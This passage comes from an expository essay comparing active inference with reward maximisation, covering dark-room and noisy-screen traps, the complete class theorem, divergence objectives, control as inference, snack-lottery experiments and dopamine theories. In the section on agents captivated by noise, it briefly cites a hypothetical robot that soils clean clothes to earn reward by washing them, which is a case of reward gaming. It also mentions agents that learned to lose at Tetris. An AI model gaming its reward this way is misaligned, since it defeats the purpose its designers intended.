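Evidence for an innate expectation must be independent of the behaviour the expectation is meant to explain. Physiology is the most promising source. Researchers can measure the body temperatures at which an animal's organs begin to fail, turn them into a distribution of expected temperatures, and predict when the animal will leave a cold shelter. This method would not work for play or music, which have no known physiological limits.

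Another test would be to raise young animals in a dim, unchanging enclosure that met all their bodily needs, and then open a door. If their expectations came only from experience, they should stay inside, but if they had an innate expectation of variety, they should go out. To compare species, researchers could raise two related populations of fish, one from caves and one from open water, in identical tanks. The theorist would have to predict from habitat alone which fish would choose the dark.

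Success in these tests would show that something innate guides the animals, but a reward theorist could call it an inherited taste. Researchers could separate the two accounts by testing the claim that one quantity, precision, governs both perception and action. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite evidence that the relief people get from a placebo varies with how confident experimenters make them that it will come. If wanting is a kind of expecting, then the more strongly an expectation alters what people feel, the harder they should work to make it true. A theory with separate beliefs and desires does not require this link, and neither does the version of active inference with separate preferences, so the test bears only on the more radical version.

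### Agents captivated by noise

Agents that seek surprise have the opposite problem, because they may sit for ever in front of a screen that shows random pictures. Suppose an agent can stay in a dark room, watch a screen that shows one of eight pictures at random, or enter an unfamiliar room with eight equally likely layouts.

| Experience | Surprise (nats) | Information gained (nats) |
|---|---|---|
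| Another hour in the dark room | 0 | 0 |
| Another random picture | 2.08 | 0 |
| First look at the unfamiliar room | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Second look at the same room | 0 | 0 |

An agent that seeks surprise looks at the new room once but watches the screen forever, while an agent that seeks information loses interest in the screen once it knows how often each picture appears. In current versions of active inference, the screen's ambiguity cancels the variety of its pictures, so the agent gains nothing by watching.

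The version that Schwartenbeck and colleagues used in 2013 lacks this protection. In it, a plan has a higher value when its outcomes are more varied and when the agent wants them more. They used it to explain why people like more variety in chocolate bars than in cars, where the differences matter more. But if an agent likes all eight pictures equally, the screen has the highest possible value, because the formula treats variety that comes from chance the same as variety that comes from the agent's own choices.

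Even an agent that seeks information has to recognise noise. A gambler who is sure that a fair roulette wheel hides a pattern expects to learn something from every spin. Measuring surprise alone does not help. In simulations in *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), a standard measure of surprise over many observations grew without limit both when a system explored noise and when it kept repeating what it already knew. The paper proposes an alternative measure that tracks whether the system is still learning.

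Agents that maximise ordinary reward can fall into such traps too. *On the universal definition of intelligence* points out that, for an agent that maximises internal reward, the state with the highest reward becomes its dark room. In its example, a robot that earns reward by cleaning dirty clothes might soil clean ones so that it can wash them again.

### People who want monotony

The fourth step of the dark-room argument, that organisms do not seek such places, is not always true. Most people spend hours in a dark, quiet room every night. Some go on silent retreats, and an ascetic may want solitude for years. Others keep repeating the same movements, which *Repeating patterns* tries to explain through prediction and learning in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

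These cases give surprise minimisation little support by themselves, since a reward theorist can say that sleep and solitude are rewarding. They also make it harder to appeal to a single innate expectation of stimulation shared by all humans. The theory has to explain why the same person wants company at noon but darkness at midnight, and why some people enjoy a week of silence that others could not bear. Expectations could vary with tiredness, habit and upbringing, but each adjustment needs its own evidence. One test would measure how strongly people react to small irregularities in a dull task, such as listening to a series of tones, and then let them stay in a quiet, dark room for as long as they liked. If people withdraw to reduce surprise, those who reacted most strongly to the irregularities should stay longest.

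## Is minimising surprise the same as maximising a reward?

Suppose one biologist says a bird maximises reward, another says it minimises surprise, and both predict that it will spend the day at the hedge. Whether they disagree depends on what the second biologist means by "minimising surprise". If the bird minimises the average surprise of its outcomes, measured against fixed preferences, the two descriptions are equivalent. But if it minimises the divergence between the outcomes it predicts and the outcomes it prefers, no reward assigned to outcomes can reproduce all its choices.

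### Translating in both directions

To turn preferences into rewards, we give each outcome a reward equal to the logarithm of its preferred probability:

r(o) = ln P\*(o)

The surprise of an outcome under these preferences is −r(o), so the plan with the lowest expected surprise is also the plan with the highest expected reward. For the opposite direction, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, make preferred probabilities proportional to the exponential of reward:

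P\*(o) = e^(βr(o)) / Z

Z is the sum of the exponentials over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The positive number β measures how strongly the agent favours the better outcomes.

Suppose a bird always finds either one berry or two, its reward is the number of berries, and β is 1. Its preferred probabilities are 0.27 for one berry and 0.73 for two. Their logarithms are −1.31 and −0.31, which are the rewards minus 2.31.

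Subtracting the same amount from every reward makes no difference if all plans have the same number of steps, but it matters if the bird can die early. With rewards of 1 and 2, a longer life is always better. After the rewards are translated into log probabilities, which are never above zero, every extra step adds surprise, so a shorter life looks better. The SMiRL agents that learned to lose at Tetris had this incentive. To avoid it, whoever does the translation has to treat death as a state that continues for all the remaining steps and give that state a very low preferred probability.

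The translation also fails in two cases. An outcome with a preferred probability of zero has a reward of minus infinity, which violates the continuity axiom. If a bird could find any number of berries, and each adds the same reward, the exponentials of the rewards add up to infinity, so no preferred probabilities exist. Neither problem arises with a finite list of outcomes and finite rewards.

### Why behaviour cannot fix beliefs and costs separately

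Friston often supports the translation with the *complete class theorem* from statistics. The theorem, as stated in *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012), holds that any admissible decision rule is optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. The paper adds that the pair need not be unique, so different combinations of beliefs and costs can produce the same decisions.

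For example, two birds hear sounds that come either from a cat or from the wind. For both, a needless flight costs 1. Each bird should flee if

P(sound|cat) × P(cat) × cost of staying > P(sound|wind) × P(wind) × 1

| Bird | Prior probability of a cat | Cost of staying near a cat | How likely the sound must be from a cat, relative to the wind, for the bird to flee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects cats | 0.5 | 3 | More than 1/3 |
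| Fears cats | 0.2 | 12 | More than 1/3 |

The birds respond identically to every possible sound, so a researcher cannot tell them apart from a record of when they flee. The researcher can do so by changing the birds' beliefs. If both live for a long time in a garden where cats cause half of all sounds, the first keeps its threshold of 1/3. The second comes to expect cats as often as the first does but still fears them more, so its threshold falls to 1/12.

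*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) describes the same problem in human movement. People who aim at a target may fall short because they believe that targets tend to be near, or because overshooting is worse for them than undershooting. When the researchers estimated both factors together, many combinations fitted the same movements. They attribute this to the model, not to their fitting method.

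Friston and colleagues remove the ambiguity between beliefs and costs by including the cost function in prior beliefs about which states will follow one another. Every behaviour can then be described in terms of beliefs alone, but this is only a convention, and it does not help anyone find out whether a bird flees because it expects cats or because it fears them.

The theorem is also limited to agents that judge a decision by its average cost over possible outcomes, and active inference also uses a cost that is not an average of this kind. This makes the theorem weaker than some of its users suggest. In the comments on Alexander's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (2018), for example, the neuroscience student Eli Sennesh cites it to show that priors and utilities are interchangeable.

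### A bird that prefers the coin toss

Suppose a bird prefers the hedge and the field equally, so each has a preferred probability of 0.5. It can fly to either place or let a coin decide. If q(o) is the predicted probability of each outcome, its expected surprise is

Σ q(o) × [ −ln P\*(o) ]

This is *linear* in the predicted probabilities, meaning that each outcome adds a fixed amount multiplied by its probability. The KL divergence from the preferred outcomes, which is the risk term of expected free energy, also subtracts the entropy of the prediction:

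D(q‖P\*) = Σ q(o) × [ −ln P\*(o) ] − H(q)

| Plan | Expected surprise | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge for certain | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Field for certain | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

A bird that minimises expected surprise is indifferent between going to the hedge, going to the field and tossing a coin to decide. If it minimises divergence instead, it prefers the coin toss to going directly to either place. Assigning rewards to the hedge and the field cannot produce this preference, because the expected reward of the toss is the average of the two rewards, which cannot be higher than both.

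This preference breaks the independence axiom. The bird is indifferent between hedge and field, so replacing the field with the hedge on tails should not matter, and the toss should be exactly as good as going to the hedge for certain. A divergence minimiser therefore has a goal that the reward hypothesis, as Bowling and colleagues define it, cannot express.

Such a bird would also be easy to exploit. It would give up almost 0.693 nats for the toss. Once the coin has landed, the bird knows where it is going, so its divergence is 0.693 again. If it then scores its plans again, it will make the same trade for another toss.

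Another of Alexander's readers raised the same difficulty with an example about fruit. Someone who values apples at 3 units and oranges at 1 wants only apples, not a mixture of 75% apples and 25% oranges. If 0.75 and 0.25 are preferred probabilities, the objection applies to an agent that minimises divergence from them, but not to one that minimises expected surprise. Expected surprise is 0.288 nats for an apple and 1.386 for an orange, so an agent that minimises it takes only apples. Divergence is 0.288 nats for apples alone and zero for the mixture, so an agent that minimises it takes the mixture.

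Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, distinguish two families of goals. *Evidence objectives* correspond to maximising reward or utility. *Divergence objectives* match the predicted future to a desired one, and they lead agents to seek information. Millidge, Seth and Buckley think divergence objectives may also explain *probability matching*, which is betting on each outcome about as often as it occurs instead of always betting on the most likely one.

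### How a defender of reward can respond

A defender of reward can let the reward depend on more than the outcome. Suppose the bird receives

r = ln P\*(o) − ln q(o)

where q(o) is the probability that it gave to the outcome beforehand. If it flies to the hedge on purpose, it receives −0.693. If the coin sends it there, it receives −0.693 + 0.693 = 0. As long as its predictions are correct, the average of this reward is the divergence with the sign changed, so a bird that maximises the reward also prefers the toss.

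Rewards that depend on an agent's beliefs predate this argument. When an agent cannot observe the state of the world, engineers often treat its beliefs as the state. Araya and colleagues extended this method to belief-dependent rewards in 2010, in work that *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) cites. An agent can then be rewarded for becoming less uncertain. If the reward equals the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, its average matches the information gain in expected free energy.

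However, the reward no longer depends only on what happens. The reward for arriving at the same hedge varies with what the bird predicted, and if the coin is biased, the reward for each result changes as well. The goal then cannot be separated from the bird's model of the world, whereas Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a ranking that does not depend on the environment. Bad predictions also increase this reward, so it works only if some other process keeps the bird's beliefs accurate.

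Another response is to let the reward depend on the agent's policy. In *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026) prove that minimising expected free energy with a fixed model belongs to a wider class of problems than ordinary reinforcement learning. The cost in this class can be any convex (bowl-shaped) function of how often the agent takes each action in each state, whereas an ordinary reward gives a linear function. The preference and ambiguity terms of expected free energy are linear, and only the entropy of the agent's future states is nonlinear.

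Because of the entropy term, there is no single value function that holds for every policy. For any particular policy, however, there is a local reward. In the bird's case it is

r(place) = ln P\*(place) − ln q(place) − 1

where q(place) is how often the present policy leads there.

| Present policy | Reward at the hedge | Reward in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge 90%, field 10% | −1.59 | 0.61 |
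| Hedge 50%, field 50% | −1 | −1 |

Under the first policy, the field gives a higher reward, so the bird goes there more often, which lowers the reward there. Milosevic and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that calculates the local reward, improves the policy a little and repeats. They prove that the gap between the policy's expected free energy and the lowest possible value shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. On a grid of 25 cells, their agent spread its time across the cells, whereas a reinforcement learner took the direct path to the goal.

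This response keeps the word "reward" but makes the hypothesis much weaker. When the bird divides its visits equally, both places give a reward of −1, so every policy gets the same reward, including one that always chooses the hedge. Maximising that final reward would therefore not make the bird divide its visits. The rule for recalculating the reward is what specifies the bird's goal. Almost any smooth function of an agent's behaviour has local rewards of this kind, so the hypothesis excludes very little if they count.

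SMiRL needs a smaller change, because its agent's state already includes a summary of the episode so far. An episode's total score depends only on what happened in it, so the expected total is an average over possible histories. SMiRL agents therefore obey the independence axiom, and an ordinary reward on the enlarged state describes their goal. The agent needs memory to pursue this goal, as it would for any goal that depends on the past.

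A reward that depends on memory cannot reproduce the preference for the coin toss. A bird rewarded for avoiding the last place it visited will divide its time equally between hedge and field, but it always knows where it is going next, so its divergence is 0.693 nats on every flight.

### When active inference makes the reward-maximising choice

The two goals can lead to the same actions even where they differ. Da Costa and colleagues worked out when this happens for agents with a finite number of states and steps. The agent must know how its actions change the world and infer its present state exactly. Its preferences must come from the reward through the exponential formula, with β approaching infinity.

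The last condition matters because entropy competes with reward when β is small. Suppose a bird can either have two berries for certain or get one or two depending on a coin flip.

| β | Preferred probability of two berries | Divergence of two for certain | Divergence of the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.434 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1.814 |

With β at 1, the bird chooses the toss, although it can only lose a berry by doing so. With β above 1.39, it takes the two berries. As β approaches infinity, the agent uses entropy only to break ties, choosing among the plans with the highest expected reward the one that leaves its future states most varied.

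Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard form of active inference is guaranteed to choose optimally only when it plans a single step ahead. It scores fixed sequences of actions, so it does not account for the agent's ability to adapt later actions to what happens in the meantime.

For example, a bird can fly to a hedge where it finds berries 70% of the time, or to a tree where the wind blows it onto the left or right branch with equal probability. From the left branch it can reach berries by flying east, and from the right branch by flying west. A bird that waits to see where it lands always gets berries. But the fixed plans "tree, then east" and "tree, then west" each succeed only half the time, so the standard scheme picks the hedge.

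*Sophisticated Inference* (2020) introduced a newer version that solves this problem. The agent works backwards from the last step, deciding what it would do in each state it might reach, and uses those decisions to choose its first action. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to *backward induction* and gives optimal actions over any finite number of steps. In practice, the agent's beliefs are approximate, so the reward it collects depends on how accurate they are.

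Some supporters conclude that expected utility, the economists' version of reward, is a special case of active inference. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) disputes two of their examples. Both use a T-shaped maze with a reward of 1 in one arm, a punishment of −1 in the other and a cue at the bottom that shows which is which. The agent has two moves. If it cannot leave an arm after entering it, guessing earns 0 on average and reading the cue first earns 1. Supporters had reported that a utility maximiser would be indifferent to the cue, but one that plans two moves ahead goes to the cue first, even without a bonus for curiosity.

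In the other example, the agent can correct a wrong guess, so guessing yields a total reward of 2 or 0, and reading the cue yields 1. An agent that cares only about the average reward has no preference between them. Economists represent a cautious agent with a utility that rises more slowly as the reward grows. If utility is the square root of reward, guessing has an average utility of 0.71 and reading the cue has a utility of 1, so the cautious agent reads the cue.

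Kuhn also describes a paraglider who can try to climb a 1-kilometre mountain, with a 60% chance of success, or a 1.5-kilometre one, with a 40% chance. Failure means ending up in a chasm. The average height is 0.6 kilometres either way and the outcomes are equally uncertain, so an active-inference agent whose preferences come from height is indifferent, while a cautious utility maximiser picks the lower mountain. But an active-inference agent whose preferences came from the square root of height would also pick the lower mountain, so the example is less damaging to active inference than it looks.

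Kuhn shows that minimising surprise and maximising utility agree exactly if the utility maximiser has a limited capacity to deliberate and the agent can observe the state of the world. They differ slightly when states are hidden. Economists can therefore interpret the entropy term as a penalty that reflects limited deliberation.

### Control as inference

Reinforcement learning has its own probabilistic version, *control as inference*. The agent assumes that its behaviour will be optimal and infers which actions it is probably taking. Its model contains an extra yes-or-no variable, "optimal", which is true with probability e^r, where r is the reward. Rewards must be zero or negative so that e^r never exceeds 1. If the hedge has a reward of 0 and the field −1, the probabilities are 1 and 0.37. By Bayes' rule, a bird that was equally likely to choose either place beforehand should go to the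 hedge with a probability of 1/1.37 = 0.73.

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, find that the two approaches differ mainly in where the model contains the goal. Control as inference keeps an unbiased forecast of the world and puts the goal in the extra variable, whereas active inference puts the goal in the forecast by giving the agent a biased prior over what it will observe. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes this as the difference between encoding goals through conditioning and encoding them through priors.

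Where modellers put the goal affects how agents explore. An active-inference agent, whose goal is in the prior, goes where it can learn something because the mathematics yields a bonus for expected information. An agent whose goal is in a separate variable explores only by varying its actions at random. But this difference disappears if modellers change the details. When Millidge and colleagues moved the bias from the prior to the probability of an observation given a state, active inference with hidden states became identical to control as inference without them. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) starts from optimal control and derives an equivalent formulation of active inference.

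Two papers from 2026 show that active inference without its information-seeking resembles reinforcement learning. *Mind Dreamer* assumes a known, deterministic world and preferences proportional to the exponential of reward. Expected free energy then reduces to the objective of *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, which rewards an agent for keeping its behaviour varied as well as for reaching its goal. Akgül and colleagues simplify the active inference objective differently and obtain two parts, both familiar from reinforcement learning: learning a model of the world and searching for a maximum-entropy policy within it.

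### What the information term is worth

Researchers can also compare the two approaches by *regret*, the reward an agent loses by not knowing the best policy from the start. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) compares active inference with Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learner that gives uncertain actions a bonus whose size depends on how far off its estimate of their value could be.

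With a fixed reward, active inference does worse. After N trials of an action, the likely error in its estimated value shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but the information from another trial shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Going from 1 trial to 100 makes the error 10 times smaller and the information 100 times smaller. An agent that explores for information therefore stops exploring too soon and may never return to the best action, in which case its regret grows in proportion to time. Kandemir and Çelikok fix this by using the square root of the information instead. Regret then grows only with the square root of time, but this guarantee is no better than that of Bayes-UCBVI.

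If an adversary keeps choosing new goals after examining the agent's data, Bayes-UCBVI's regret in the worst case grows almost in proportion to the number of episodes, because its bonus suits one particular reward. The repaired active-inference agent's regret still grows with the square root of time, because knowledge of how the world works is useful for any goal. The same advantage could help an animal whose set points change with experience. Some reinforcement learners share it, since they also measure their uncertainty without reference to a particular reward.

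### What still differs when behaviour is the same

Even if the two theories are made to agree about everything a bird does in one garden, they differ about where its goal comes from. Reinforcement learning usually places the source outside the agent's model, and active inference places it inside. According to Sajid and colleagues, a reward function specifies how an agent should behave, while prior preferences describe how it wishes to behave. This difference affects what a researcher has to explain next, but the theories will predict the same choices for the bird until someone proposes how preferences or rewards arise.

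The theories also differ about what the bird's brain must represent. All active-inference agents are *model-based*, meaning that they forecast where their actions will lead. A reinforcement learner may instead be *model-free*, storing one value for each action without forecasting its results. If the bird sees a gardener cut down the hedge, a model-based agent goes elsewhere at once, while a model-free one flies to the hedge as usual and changes its habit only after finding no berries. Evidence of such habits would count against a purely model-based account, but evidence of forecasting would not favour active inference over model-based reinforcement learning.

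Learning also helps tell the two apart. In simple reinforcement learning, reward directly adjusts the value of an action. In the active-inference scheme that Da Costa and colleagues describe, the agent counts how often each state produces a reward. Suppose a bird has found berries on 7 of 10 visits to one hedge and on 70 of 100 visits to another. A learner that stores only averages should treat the two hedges alike, whereas one that keeps counts should be keener to revisit the less familiar hedge. More elaborate reinforcement learners also keep counts, so this test can rule out only the simple ones.

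Finally, reward theories and active inference differ in which behaviour they make easy to predict. A reward theorist who knows how much a bird values berries can predict how it will respond when the field yields twice as many. An active-inference theorist must first specify how the larger meal changes the bird's preferences. But if the average meal stays the same and only the odds or the opportunity to learn changes, active inference gives a definite prediction, while a reward theorist has to add a bonus for variety or information.

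That prediction depends on β, which sets how much reward a nat of information is worth. Kandemir and Çelikok point out that the core theory does not specify β. Researchers would have to estimate it from an animal's choices in one task and use the same value in another. If each task needed its own β, active inference would have no advantage over a reward with an adjustable bonus. Lotteries suit this test because an experimenter can change the entropy of the outcomes while keeping their average value the same. One group has already tried this with people choosing between lotteries for snacks.

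## Evidence from human choices and from dopamine

In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) tested 20 students in Salzburg who had not eaten for at least three and a half hours and knew they would win a real snack. Each student first rated 18 snacks. The experimenters kept the six in the middle of each student's ranking, so that nobody played for a snack they loved or disliked.

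Each student then made 300 choices between two lotteries. Each lottery contained one to four different snacks, all equally likely to be drawn. At the end, the experimenters picked one of the student's chosen lotteries at random and drew the prize from it. In half the trials, the two lotteries had nearly the same average rating but different numbers of snacks.

### Why a surprise minimiser should prefer the mixed lottery

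The active-inference model in this study minimises divergence from preferred outcomes, so it favours variety, like the bird that preferred a coin toss. If a student likes all six snacks equally, each has a preferred probability of 1/6.

| Snacks in the lottery | Expected surprise under the preferences | Entropy of the draw | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.792 | 0 | 1.792 |
| 2 | 1.792 | 0.693 | 1.099 |
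| 4 | 1.792 | 1.386 | 0.405 |

A student who maximised expected utility would not care which lottery to play. The model ranks four snacks above one and, with precision set to 1, selects them four times out of five.

Someone who minimises surprise can still seek entropy, which is average surprise, because the model calculates the two from different sets of probabilities. A cookie from the four-snack lottery has a surprise of 1.792 nats under the student's preferences and 1.386 under the student's forecast. The divergence is the average gap between the two kinds of surprise, and a less certain forecast narrows it.

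Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe the preference as keeping one's options open. In *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization*, Hartwig and Peters (2021) argue that an agent living off a rich source may need alternatives when the source dries up. That is a good reason to keep options one can choose between later, but in the snack lottery the snack is chosen at random.

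Newer versions of active inference do not always make the same prediction. If a modeller treats the winning snack as a hidden state that the draw reveals, the theory still predicts a preference for variety. If the modeller treats the draw as noise within a single known state, the draw's ambiguity cancels its entropy, and all three lotteries in the table score 1.792.

### What the students chose

Schwartenbeck and colleagues tried to predict each choice from how the two lotteries differed in expected utility, entropy and risk, defined as the variance of the utilities. All 20 students favoured the lottery with the higher expected utility. Sixteen favoured higher entropy, 14 of them significantly, while three significantly avoided it. Ten sought risk and ten avoided it.

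A statistical comparison then favoured the model that included entropy. Its exceedance probability, which is the probability that it describes more people than its rival does, was 0.99 overall and 0.92 for the trials with closely matched utilities.

The group also compared the full active-inference model with an expected-utility version, which lacked the entropy term. Both had the same number of adjustable parameters, so the full model had no extra freedom to fit the data. The full model fitted 15 students better, and expected utility fitted the other five better. But with one fixed precision for everybody, instead of a separate estimate for each student, the two models' total scores were almost equal.

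The most direct test used trials on which active inference gave one lottery at least a 70% probability of being chosen and expected utility gave it 55% or less. Students chose that lottery 75% of the time. This figure comes from 18 students, because two others had no such trials. The test was also not fully independent, because the experimenters had fitted both models to the same choices.

In a second experiment, 19 students chose between sets of one to four colours and then saw a square in one of the colours from their chosen set. The colours brought no material reward, but the students still preferred the larger sets. Schwartenbeck and colleagues take this as evidence that people seek entropy even when it brings them nothing useful.

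### Could it be a taste for variety?

Schwartenbeck and colleagues acknowledge that a utility model could include a bonus for entropy, though active inference predicts the preference for entropy without one. They did not test their model against a utility model with this bonus.

A bonus for variety better explains the choices of the three students who avoided variety than the active-inference model does. The bonus can be negative for some people, but the model's entropy term always favours the more varied lottery, so the model could account for these students only through their preferences for particular snacks.

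Both experiments also leave open what people liked about the larger sets. Because every snack in a lottery was equally likely, entropy rose whenever the number of snacks rose. The students may have enjoyed looking at more things, or imagining more prizes. Lotteries with unequal odds would distinguish these explanations from a preference for entropy. Suppose a student likes all the snacks equally, and one lottery contains four with chances of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, while another contains two with even chances. The four-snack lottery has an entropy of 0.588 nats and the two-snack lottery 0.693. A student who seeks entropy should choose the two-snack lottery, and one who likes seeing more snacks should choose the other.

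If people value the uncertainty of the draw itself, a reward attached only to the snacks cannot describe their goal. The present results do not establish that people value this uncertainty. They also do not show that a theory can do without something like reward, since utility influenced choices throughout and the active-inference model needed a preference for each snack.

### When surprise makes a reward worth less

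Other experiments suggest that people dislike surprise, at least when money is involved. Sumiya and Katahira (2020), in *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning*, keep reward in their model but subtract a penalty for surprise:

S = r − d × |r − Q|

Here r is the reward, Q is the reward the person expected, and d sets the size of the penalty. The person then moves Q part of the way towards S, rather than towards r. "Surprise" in this model means the size of the error in predicted reward, whether the reward was better or worse than expected.

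Suppose one option always pays 20 cents and another pays 0 or 40 cents with equal chances. For any expectation between 0 and 40 cents, the average error on the risky option is 20 cents. If d is 0.25, surprise lowers the risky option's value by an average of 5 cents, so it comes to seem worth about 15 cents and the person prefers the sure 20.

Sumiya and Katahira tested the model on data from 16 people who had faced choices of this kind. The model fitted the data better than three other learning models, including one in which people learn at different rates from good and bad news. The estimated penalty was reliably above zero. The model also fitted best in a second set of data, from 163 people choosing among four options whose payoffs all averaged €250 but varied by different amounts.

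These findings are compatible with the snack experiment because people may enjoy variety among equally good prizes and still dislike not knowing how good the prize will be. If someone likes cookies and crisps equally, drawing either produces no error in predicted reward, even though the person could not know which it would be. Winning nothing when the average prize is 20 produces a large error. Active inference can accommodate the caution about money only through the preferences it assigns to the amounts, because its entropy term favours the gamble.

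Surprise can also help people decide which of their beliefs to trust. Wurm, Ernst and Steinhauser (2024), in *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem*, had 48 people make two decisions on each trial and then see two coloured scores, without being told which score belonged to which decision. Their proposed model has two reward learners, one for each possible pairing of decisions and scores, and control gradually shifts to the learner whose predictions are less often wrong. The model thus minimises surprise to choose between the pairings, but it still chooses actions to maximise reward. In simulations, it ended up favouring the correct pairing in 999 of 1,000 runs. The participants were less accurate, but they also responded more to the score that their decision had caused.

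### Paying for control and for early news

Animals sometimes want information they cannot use. In a 2009 experiment by Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka, monkeys could choose to see either a symbol that revealed how much water they were about to receive or one that revealed nothing. Their choice did not affect how much water they got, but they came to prefer the informative symbol.

This looks like the drive to resolve uncertainty in active inference. However, the monkeys would soon have found out how much water they were getting when it arrived. An agent that valued information only by its amount would have no reason to want it a few seconds earlier. Active inference therefore also needs an assumption that makes earlier information better, such as a penalty for every moment of uncertainty. A reward theory needs an extra assumption too, perhaps that good news is pleasant before the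 reward arrives.

People will also give up money for control. In *The Control Premium* (2014), David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler let participants bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Participants bet on themselves more often than would have maximised their expected earnings, given how likely they thought each answer was to be right, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of those earnings. A wish for predictable winnings does not explain this, because the partner's answer was sometimes the safer bet. The result fits theories that treat control as a goal, though a reward theorist can say that being in charge is rewarding.

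### Dopamine as an error in predicted reward

Choices alone do not rule out any of these additions, so both sides have looked for evidence in the brain. They have concentrated on dopamine, a chemical messenger that midbrain neurons release into areas such as the striatum, a deep structure involved in learning and selecting actions.

The standard account comes from Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*. They proposed that brief changes in the firing of dopamine neurons signal a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal predicted and what it now has or can expect:

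δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, V(t) is the predicted sum of rewards from that time on, and γ is the discount factor. The animal corrects its prediction in proportion to δ, so learning stops when δ is zero.

In the key recordings, monkeys learned to touch a lever when a small light came on to receive fruit juice. The table gives the errors for a drop of juice worth 1, with γ set to 1 for simplicity.

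| Event | Reward now | Prediction before | Prediction after | Error | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredicted juice | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Light, after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | Burst |
| Juice after the light | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No change |
| No juice after the light | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Drop |

The drop came when the juice was due, so the neurons' activity reflected the timing of the reward as well as its size. Most of the neurons behaved like this, and they did not respond with the same bursts to unpleasant events such as a puff of air on the hand. New stimuli that caught the monkeys' attention also set off bursts, usually for only a few presentations, and this finding fits the equation less well.

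Later work linked the dopamine signal more closely to what animals want. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* compares a gamble that gives 0.5 or 0.8 millilitres of liquid with one that gives 0.1 or 1.2. Both average 0.65 millilitres, but the animals' choices implied that the wider gamble was worth more to them. A learning model trained on the neurons' responses ranked the gambles the same way. Entropy cannot explain the difference, because both gambles have two equally likely outcomes and therefore the same entropy.

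### Dopamine as confidence

Friston, Shiner and colleagues (2012) argue in *Dopamine, Affordance and Active Inference* that dopamine encodes precision, a measure of confidence in a signal. They point out that, at the junctions between neurons, dopamine changes how strongly a neuron responds to its other inputs. A measure of confidence should work the same way, strengthening or weakening a signal's influence without adding content of its own. On this view, a burst of dopamine after a light means that the light is a reliable guide to what comes next.

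*Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference* (FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston, 2015) applies the idea to choices between plans. The probability of choosing a plan is proportional to e^(precision × value), where value is the negative of the plan's divergence from preferred outcomes. If one of two plans has a value 1 higher than the other, an agent with a precision of 4 chooses it 98% of the time, while an agent with a precision of 0.1 chooses it 52% of the time, which is close to chance. The simulated car that stopped climbing its hill had lost precision in a similar way.

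The agent works out its precision from how well things are going:

precision = α / (β − expected value)

The expected value is never above zero. If α is 4 and β is 1, a light that raises the expected value from −3 to −1 raises precision from 1 to 2, and the model predicts a burst of dopamine. If the expected juice then arrives, little changes. If it does not, expected value and precision both fall. The simulated signal therefore moves from the juice to the light during learning and drops when the juice fails to come, much as in the monkeys.

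Some evidence from people supports this account. *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* reports that the model's precision predicted activity in a dopamine-rich part of the brain while people decided whether to accept an offer or wait for a better one. But good news usually raises both confidence and predicted reward, so the activity could reflect either. In *The phantastic organ*, Friston and Parr (2026) accept that the two accounts make the same predictions about ordinary rewards, so only special cases can distinguish them.

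### Where the two accounts come apart

Learning without dopamine is one such case. An animal deprived of dopamine should learn nothing about rewards if dopamine carries the error that drives learning, but if dopamine carries confidence, the animal should still learn and fail only to act on what it has learned. FitzGerald and colleagues simulated the loss of dopamine by holding precision at 0.1 for 32 trials. The agent chose almost at random, but as soon as they restored normal precision, it did about as well as an agent that had never lost it. They cite several studies of people and animals in which a lack of dopamine impaired performance more than learning.

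Friston and Parr observe that medication for Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine neurons die, improves patients' movements before they have had time to learn anything. This is also a problem for the claim that dopamine only drives learning. It is less of a problem for the 1997 account by Schultz and colleagues, which already allowed the dopamine signal to influence choices directly as well.

Artificial stimulation seems to support the teaching account, because animals come to prefer whatever action sets off their dopamine neurons. FitzGerald and colleagues explain this preference as the result of a false inference. When they forced precision up to 16 after a loss, the simulated agent inferred that it had won, because only a win would explain its confidence. It then came to prefer an option that never won over one that won half the time.

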